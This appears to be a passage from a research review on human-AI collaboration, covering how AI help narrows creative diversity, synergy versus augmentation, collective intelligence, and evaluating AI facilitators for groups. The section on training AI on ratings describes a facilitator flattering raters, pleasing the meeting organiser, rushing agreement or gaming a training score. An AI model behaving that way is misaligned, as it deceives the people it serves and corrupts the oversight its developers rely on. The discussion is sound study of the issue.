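The researchers then gave three models a profile of each participant, including age, education, native language and politics, and had the models write metaphors as that person. The most varied set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75.3% as diverse as the set people wrote without AI. Even people who had seen the AI's metaphors wrote more varied ones than any of the models did. The models' metaphors became more varied when they wrote in the participants' native languages and then translated, but they were still less varied than people's.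 Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, eventually turned about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words into gibberish.

In contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that answers from ten models with random personas were 95% as diverse as those of unaided people. They combined the models, whereas Dong and Yakura tested each one separately. Their personas also had interests (one was a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington, D.C.), which probably suggest more ideas than an age or a level of education does. The tasks and measures differed too. Together, the results suggest that a single model given demographic profiles is a poor substitute for diverse people, but not that AI cannot produce a varied set of ideas.

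### Where a person should join an AI writing process

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the word-guessing game, tested where to put a person in a mostly automated creative process. Each story was planned, drafted, and then reviewed and revised twice. GPT-4 Turbo did everything except the one job assigned to people.

| Job done by people | Diversity of the final stories |
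|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

For comparison, stories written entirely by AI had a diversity of 0.19, and those written entirely by people 0.53. Having one person plan the story therefore closed roughly half of that gap. Planning and drafting produced similar variety at first, but more of the planners' variety survived the AI's revisions. The AI mostly reworded or expanded the existing text, while people more often removed or changed parts of the plot. Reviewers made little difference because they could only offer advice, which the AI often didn't follow.

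Having people revise the stories preserved the most variety, perhaps partly because they revised each story twice but planned it only once. Revising may also have made the stories less creative. Independent readers rated the creativity of the final stories 4.54 out of 7 when people revised them, compared with 5.10 for AI alone and 4.35 for people alone. Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning because it kept creativity close to the AI's level. However, each version had only about 24 stories, and the differences in creativity between the four jobs were not statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, so the best job for a person may have changed.

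### Why the outputs converge

The most direct cause is that everyone starts from the same model's defaults. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o list 100 product ideas at a time, the ideas' diversity was 0.679, but it fell to 0.452 when they asked for one idea in each of 100 separate sessions. The separate sessions resemble a hundred people each asking a chatbot for one idea, since a model can avoid repeating itself within a list but not across separate conversations.

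Anchoring brings these defaults into people's own work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers who were offered AI ideas were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were. Anchoring reduces variety most when the model's suggestions are already similar, because it wouldn't make people's work alike if everyone received a different idea.

When people delegate more of the writing to an AI, more of its text stays in the final product. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports experiments in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The model's complete drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories opened with someone waking up, but people's edits made the final texts more varied than the drafts. People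 with more AI experience relied more on the model's suggestions and wrote more similar texts. The researchers didn't assign experience at random, so it may not have caused these differences.

Mikeda (2026) also argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that people who use AI get a lot of practice at guiding and refining its output, but little at judging whether someone else would produce the same thing. The paper has no new data to test this theory, but it is plausible because an ordinary chatbot doesn't show users what other people are making.

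### How well the remedies work

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to make AI product ideas more varied.

| Source of 100 product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, combined | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step instructions to vary its ideas | 0.698 |
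| GPT-4o with the basic prompt | 0.679 |
| AI told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |

Combining models from four companies produced nearly as much variety as the students did, but the most varied of those models scored 0.756 by itself. The main advantage of combining them may be that a company using them doesn't need to know which one is best. Giving GPT-4o random personas closed about four-fifths of the gap in variety between it and the students.

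In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, using five models with personas increased diversity most when people contributed least. Relative to the diversity of unaided answers, the gain was about 45 points when people copied the AI and 13 to 18 points when people supplied ideas and the AI wrote the answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote, the change ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of eight.

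Nguyen and colleagues also let people ask for new ideas or drafts as they worked. This preserved more variety in some cases, but the researchers had also changed who wrote the answer, so the extra exchanges may not explain the benefit. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, people offered a bonus for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Their own edits seem to have mattered more.

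The metaphor and story-planning experiments support having people come up with the ideas first. But Nguyen and colleagues found more variety when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers than when the roles were reversed.

These results are consistent with each other if variety depends mainly on how much of the final text the AI determines. The AI's ideas in that experiment were phrases of three to five words, which people had to develop themselves. In the metaphor experiment, an AI idea was a finished metaphor that people could submit unchanged. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in their measure, the texts of people who had AI help with only the explanation also became more alike. Having people think first preserves the variety of ideas, but the AI can still make the wording more uniform.

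**Diverse contributors.** Recruiting people with different backgrounds helps, but it doesn't make up for giving them all the same suggestions. Non-native speakers who saw the AI's metaphors produced less varied metaphors than native speakers without AI. Those who used the AI in their own language produced the most varied metaphors of anyone who had AI. But they had chosen to do so, and the language may not explain the difference.

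### Can better prompts or careful selection solve the problem?

Some of the loss is avoidable. A good prompt can bring even an older model close to human variety, as the results for random personas show. In Jo and Raghavan's pitch experiment, people using AI also produced more varied work when the bonus rewarded originality instead of quality. The smaller story experiment found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. People using AI still produced less variety than people writing alone, and technical quality was somewhat lower under the originality bonus.

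However, telling the AI to make each idea bolder can make the ideas more alike. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried this, many of the products ended up with added scents, though each idea may have seemed more unusual on its own. The successful prompts gave the AI a different starting point each time, so someone has to organise the starting points across the whole set.

Another approach is to generate many ideas and keep the best. When GPT-4o generated 1,000 ideas instead of 100, the average distance from each student idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Selection can't recover an idea the AI never produced, and people who used AI at Procter & Gamble were worse at picking their best idea even from a list of five.

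These remedies are most practical for an organisation that controls the whole set of works. A publisher commissioning 50 stories can give each writer a different starting point and reject near-duplicates. Writers working separately at home can't compare their drafts, but Mikeda suggests that AI tools could show them how close their work is to the AI's typical output. This would give each writer some of the information the publisher has.

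## Measuring the value of AI by what the group achieves

Suppose a team of three scores 76 out of 100 on a task with an AI's help. Whether the AI was worth using depends on how well the alternatives would have done.

| Alternative | Score | Difference made by the AI | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team without AI | 70 | +6 | Whether the AI helps this team |
| The team with a human facilitator | 74 | +2 | Whether the AI helps more than a person would |
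| The three people working separately, with their answers combined | 72 | +4 | Whether the meeting is worth holding |
| The best member working alone | 75 | +1 | Whether the task needs a team |
| The AI working alone | 80 | −4 | Whether the task needs people |

A company that compared this result only with that of people working without AI would see a six-point improvement and miss that the AI could have done better alone. Researchers call the gain over people without AI "augmentation", which here is 76 − 70 = 6. They call the gain over either people alone or AI alone, whichever does better, "synergy", which here is 76 − 80 = −4.

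Few of the experiments described so far made more than one or two of these comparisons, and some comparisons don't make sense for every system. Quori had no copy of the ratings, so it could not have chosen a candidate alone. Nobody can mark an AI's division of a charity budget as right or wrong. But the comparison with AI alone matters for a chatbot like Alex. Even when Alex had every fact about the pilots, about a third of teams chose the wrong pilot, so an airline would want to know how often Alex was right by itself.

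### Why people can make an AI's results worse

Suppose a task consists of 100 decisions. The AI alone would get 80 right, and the people alone would get 70 right. The people know the answer to 12 of the 20 the AI gets wrong, so together they would get 92 right if the people always knew when to overrule the AI. Instead, the people correct four of its mistakes and overrule eight of its right answers, which gives 80 + 4 − 8 = 76.

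Knowing that the AI is better on average doesn't solve this, because people who always followed it would score only 80. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a proof that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers depends only on each side's overall accuracy. To score higher, people need some way to tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

People may be better at judging when to rely on AI if they are good at the task themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to leave the reviews to the AI. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy because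 the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. When people were better than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Compared with whichever was better alone, the combination averaged 0.27 worse on decision tasks and 0.19 better on tasks that involved creating something, though that gain could be due to chance.

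Most of those experiments used older AI that made predictions or classified images. In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
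| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results that included AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Generative AI has therefore not made synergy the norm. The margins of error for the two synergy figures overlap, so the loss may not have grown. The loss may also be slightly overstated in both analyses, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to favour a score raised by chance.

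Fewer than one in ten of the newer results included a test of AI working alone, and those experiments may not be typical. AI agents can also misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the latest models. As models improve, AI alone becomes harder to beat, so people could gain more from using AI while synergy falls.

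Synergy was higher when people and AI did different parts of a task (p = 0.031). These experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense because a clear division of labour leaves fewer chances to overrule a correct answer.

Feedback might help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the experiments in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone when the AI explained its advice and people learned whether their decisions had been right. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Hiring panels rarely get such feedback, since they seldom find out how a rejected candidate would have done.

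Some people are also better at working with AI than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed test results from 667 people. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but a gain over people's solo scores shows only augmentation. People who were good at working out what others think and know did better than others with AI but not alone, so a company can't tell how well someone will use AI from their solo test score.

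*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing people with and without AI doesn't show where the gain came from. People with AI may have combined their knowledge with the AI's or simply copied its answers. The paper argues against simple copying using Riedl and Weidmann's data, in which people who worked well with AI on problems it could solve also tended to work well with it on problems it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80).

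### Are some groups better at everything?

All these comparisons cover one task at a time, but real teams do different kinds of work, such as brainstorming and dividing a budget. A general measure of how well a group works would let researchers test whether an AI improves the group's performance across tasks or only one of its results.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the basis of intelligence testing. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. The researchers then calculated a collective intelligence score, called *c*:

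1. They gave each group a score for each task.
2. They calculated how strongly each pair of tasks correlated. The average was 0.28, so groups that did well on one task tended to do somewhat better on the others.
3. They used factor analysis to find the weighted combination of the five scores that accounted for the most variation between groups.
4. Each group's total on that combination was its *c*.

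This combination accounted for 43% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the share is:

share = (1 + 4r) / 5

A single factor would explain 20% of the variation in scores on five tasks even if the tasks were unrelated, and 42% if the correlation between them were 0.28. When the researchers counted only the variation that the tasks had in common, the figure was 31%.

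The better evidence for *c* is that it predicted how well groups did on a new task. Each group later played draughts against a computer, and its performance correlated 0.52 with its *c* and 0.18 with its members' average intelligence, which was not statistically significant. A second study, of 152 groups, had similar results.

Groups had a higher *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they took speaking turns more evenly. Satisfaction, motivation and group cohesion did not predict it. An AI that evens out turns won't necessarily raise *c*, though. Members of capable groups may share the conversation more evenly because they all have something useful to add.

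Critics doubt that there is one such ability. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that *c* explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups hadn't tried and so did badly on everything, which made the tasks look more closely related than they were. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation.

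The largest body of evidence for a general factor of collective intelligence, *c*, comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. How members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skills and the make-up of the group. This is encouraging for designers of AI facilitators, because it's easier to change how a group works than who is in it.

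But these studies all used the researchers' own set of tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, note that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which reached different conclusions. They also cite research by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own study, two factors fitted the data better than one, but its 29 groups are too few to settle the question.

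The predictions also look weaker in a wider set of studies. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a further task. That is half the figure for draughts and accounts for only about 7% of the variation. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, which analyses as many studies and groups as Riedl and colleagues did, supports a compromise in which a general ability sits above separate abilities for memory, attention and reasoning.

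Even if *c* turns out to be several abilities, the method used to measure it is useful for testing AI. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, a chapter for the OECD, Woolley explains that the tasks should require different kinds of teamwork: generating ideas, choosing an answer, resolving conflicting interests and carrying out a plan together. In one test of conflicting interests, each member secretly picks a number. Everyone does best if all pick 5, but those who pick 5 lose points if anyone picks 1. An AI that is good at drawing out private facts might not help here, because success depends on trust.

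If the AI solves the puzzles itself, the group's score will rise even if its members work together no better than before. Researchers could check for this by testing the group again without the AI.

### Testing human leaders with AI followers

Another way to measure a person's contribution is to move them between many groups. If groups keep doing better than expected when that person leads them, the leader probably deserves some of the credit.

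Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, did this with 249 leaders. Each led six groups of three people and six groups of three AI followers based on GPT-4o. The task was a hidden profile with two changes. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them and combine their clues. The leader then estimated how likely each possible answer was, instead of picking one.

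The choice of leader made a large difference. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after the researchers corrected for imprecision in both tests. When they also allowed for skills such as typing speed and puzzle-solving, it was 0.69.

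Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but did not write more words. Testing a leader with AI followers cost $23, compared with $114 with human followers, and did not require getting four people online at the same time.

The AI followers were not perfect substitutes for human ones. Leaders who wrote more positively did better with human followers, but this link was weaker with AI. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested better ways to solve the puzzle. Weidmann and colleagues have not yet shown that the test predicts success in a real job.

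Researchers could use the same method to evaluate an AI facilitator by assigning it to many randomly chosen human groups. Testing it on AI groups would be cheaper but riskier. AI followers may be realistic enough to show which leaders ask good questions, but they wouldn't show whether a facilitator's messages embarrass people or make them stop listening to each other.

### Adding up gains when people want different things

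In the hiring task, everyone benefited from the same result. When members want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their gains into a measure of the group's welfare.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe run departments that share a budget. An AI mediator could help them reach any of three agreements. The table shows how many points each person would gain from each agreement, compared with having no agreement.

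| Agreement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Smallest gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund Ana's and Ben's projects | 10 | 8 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 80 |
| Give everyone the same gain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | **4** | 64 |
| Fund most of Ana's and Ben's projects and some of Chloe's | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 3 | **108** |

Each measure ranks a different agreement first. The sum, which is the same measure as the joint points in the jersey dispute, is largest when Ana's and Ben's projects are funded. The smallest gain, which depends only on the member who gains least, is largest under the equal agreement. The product, which John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950, is largest under the third agreement.

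The sum makes most sense when the winners can compensate the others, for instance if Ana and Ben can give Chloe part of their budgets. The smallest gain is a better measure when a bad outcome for one person would be serious, but it leaves out everyone else's gains, so an agreement worth 4 to each person ranks above one worth 100, 100 and 3.

The product falls between the two. Doubling Chloe's gain raises it as much as doubling Ana's, and it is zero if anyone gains nothing. It works only when nobody loses, because two losses multiplied together give a positive number.

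The product also has an advantage when people use different scales. If Chloe's figures were all five times higher, the equal agreement would rank first by sum and the third agreement would rank first by smallest gain. The ranking by product would stay the same, because all three products would be five times higher.

Researchers need to choose a measure before they see the results, or they could pick whichever makes their AI look best. They should also report each person's gain or loss, because an AI that moved this group from the third agreement to the first would raise the sum by four points but leave Chloe with two fewer.

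### Why 414 people may count as 207

Members of the same group hear the same arguments and see the same messages from the AI, so their answers tend to be similar. If Ana enjoyed the discussion, Ben, who was in her group, probably did too, so asking him adds less information than asking someone from another group.

The hiring experiment had 138 groups of three, or 414 people. For ratings that people give individually, such as how satisfied they were, this formula estimates how many independent people that is worth:

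effective number = people / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people per group, and ρ is the within-group correlation, or how similar the answers of two members of the same group are. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 414 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 207. It would be 414 if members' answers were unrelated, and 138, the number of groups, if members of the same group always gave the same answer. The reduction is greater for larger groups. In groups of five, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the effective number to a third of the actual number of people.

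Ignoring this can make a chance difference look like an effect of the AI. If whole groups either have the AI or don't, a researcher who treated these 414 people as independent could report p = 0.05 when the correct value was about 0.17. Researchers can avoid this error by averaging each group's answers before comparing groups, or by using a statistical model that allows for the similarity.

Studies of groups need many participants because the unit of analysis is the group. Parisi and colleagues planned their charity study on this basis, with every group trying each version. By their formula and the usual thresholds, a study needs 197 groups, or 591 people if each group has three, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many.

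Sometimes the unit of analysis is larger still. In Project Deal, one agent's purchase could displace another's, so testing whether better agents increase total trade meant comparing whole markets, and there were only four. Collective diversity is likewise a property of a whole set of works, so comparing it properly requires several sets.

### Training AI on one person's ratings

Developers commonly train LLMs on people's preferences. Someone compares two replies and picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict such choices. The LLM then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly.

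Training an AI facilitator on one group member's ratings can teach it the wrong habits. If Ben proposes a budget that leaves out Chloe's costs, the AI can thank him or ask about the costs. Ben may prefer the thanks, but the question is more likely to lead to a good budget. If only Ben rates the reply, the training data won't include Chloe's opinion.

Collecting ratings from all three would help but not solve the problem, because most people in the charity study preferred an AI facilitator that did not increase their agreement. Parisi and colleagues warn that training on such preferences rewards facilitators that feel effective. They add that novelty may explain some of the preference, and that only a longer study could show this. An AI could also learn to please whoever organises the meeting instead of the people in it.

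Developers could instead reward the AI for what the group achieves. This is harder, because a discussion in which the AI sends ten messages can produce ten ratings but only one decision. That decision also depends on the people, so it's difficult to tell which message helped.

A single measure of the result could also create bad incentives. If developers reward an AI for agreement, it may rush people into agreeing. Rewarding it for the sum of gains may lead it to sacrifice Chloe's interests. Developers would need to combine several measures and keep some out of training, so that they can check whether the AI has helped the group or only learned to raise its training score.

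### Benchmarks for people and AI together

Most benchmarks test an AI alone and use human performance as the standard to beat. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that this approach has driven rapid progress but focuses on replacing people. In 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations" as an alternative. *UpBench* (2025) describes these as tests in which people and AI would solve tasks together, to measure how well the AI supports people.

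*CentaurEval* (2025) applies this idea to programming. Its designers looked for tasks that current models can't solve alone and that are too tedious for people to do efficiently without AI, then checked them against a range of leading models. Researchers can use these tasks to find out which AI works best with people, but not to estimate how common synergy is in ordinary programming, because the designers selected tasks that require it. The tasks also go out of date once a newer model can solve them alone.

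A benchmark can also test what people learn from the AI. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, a study of how well models pass on knowledge, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 118 people first develop ideas with a model. An AI could be excellent at solving problems but poor at explaining its solutions, which would make it less useful to a team that has to defend a decision.

A benchmark for groups would also need members with different information and different aims. It could include a hidden-profile task, a negotiation with known priorities and a creative task rated by independent judges. The tasks would have to be more realistic than usual, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Paying hundreds of groups to test every new model would be expensive, so developers might use simulated groups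 to find weak designs and human groups for the final test.

### An evaluation plan

A company that wants to know whether an AI facilitator helps its 200 project teams could randomly assign a third of them to the AI, a third to a trained human facilitator and a third to neither. With about 67 teams in each condition, it would have a good chance of detecting a fairly large difference, around half a standard deviation, but not a much smaller one. Some of the teams' tasks should have known answers, and the AI and individual members should also attempt these alone. After three months, every team would complete a new set of tasks without a facilitator.

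| | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Correct answers on the test tasks, and the quality of real work as rated by people who don't know which teams had the AI | The AI or the best member does better alone |
| Distribution | Each member's gain, and how much money or support each option gets | The total rises but the same people keep losing, or money shifts for no clear reason |
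| Process | Private facts shared, replies to one another's points, and time spent | Members reply to the AI but not to each other |
| Perception | Private ratings of fairness, trust and feeling heard | Ratings rise but results don't |
| Lasting effects | Results and participation without the AI, and whether earlier decisions still look sound | Teams that had the AI now do worse than teams that never had it |

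The company should also decide in advance which results would justify keeping the AI. It might keep an AI that halves the length of meetings but leaves decisions unchanged, and drop one that improves the average decision by repeatedly overriding the same department.
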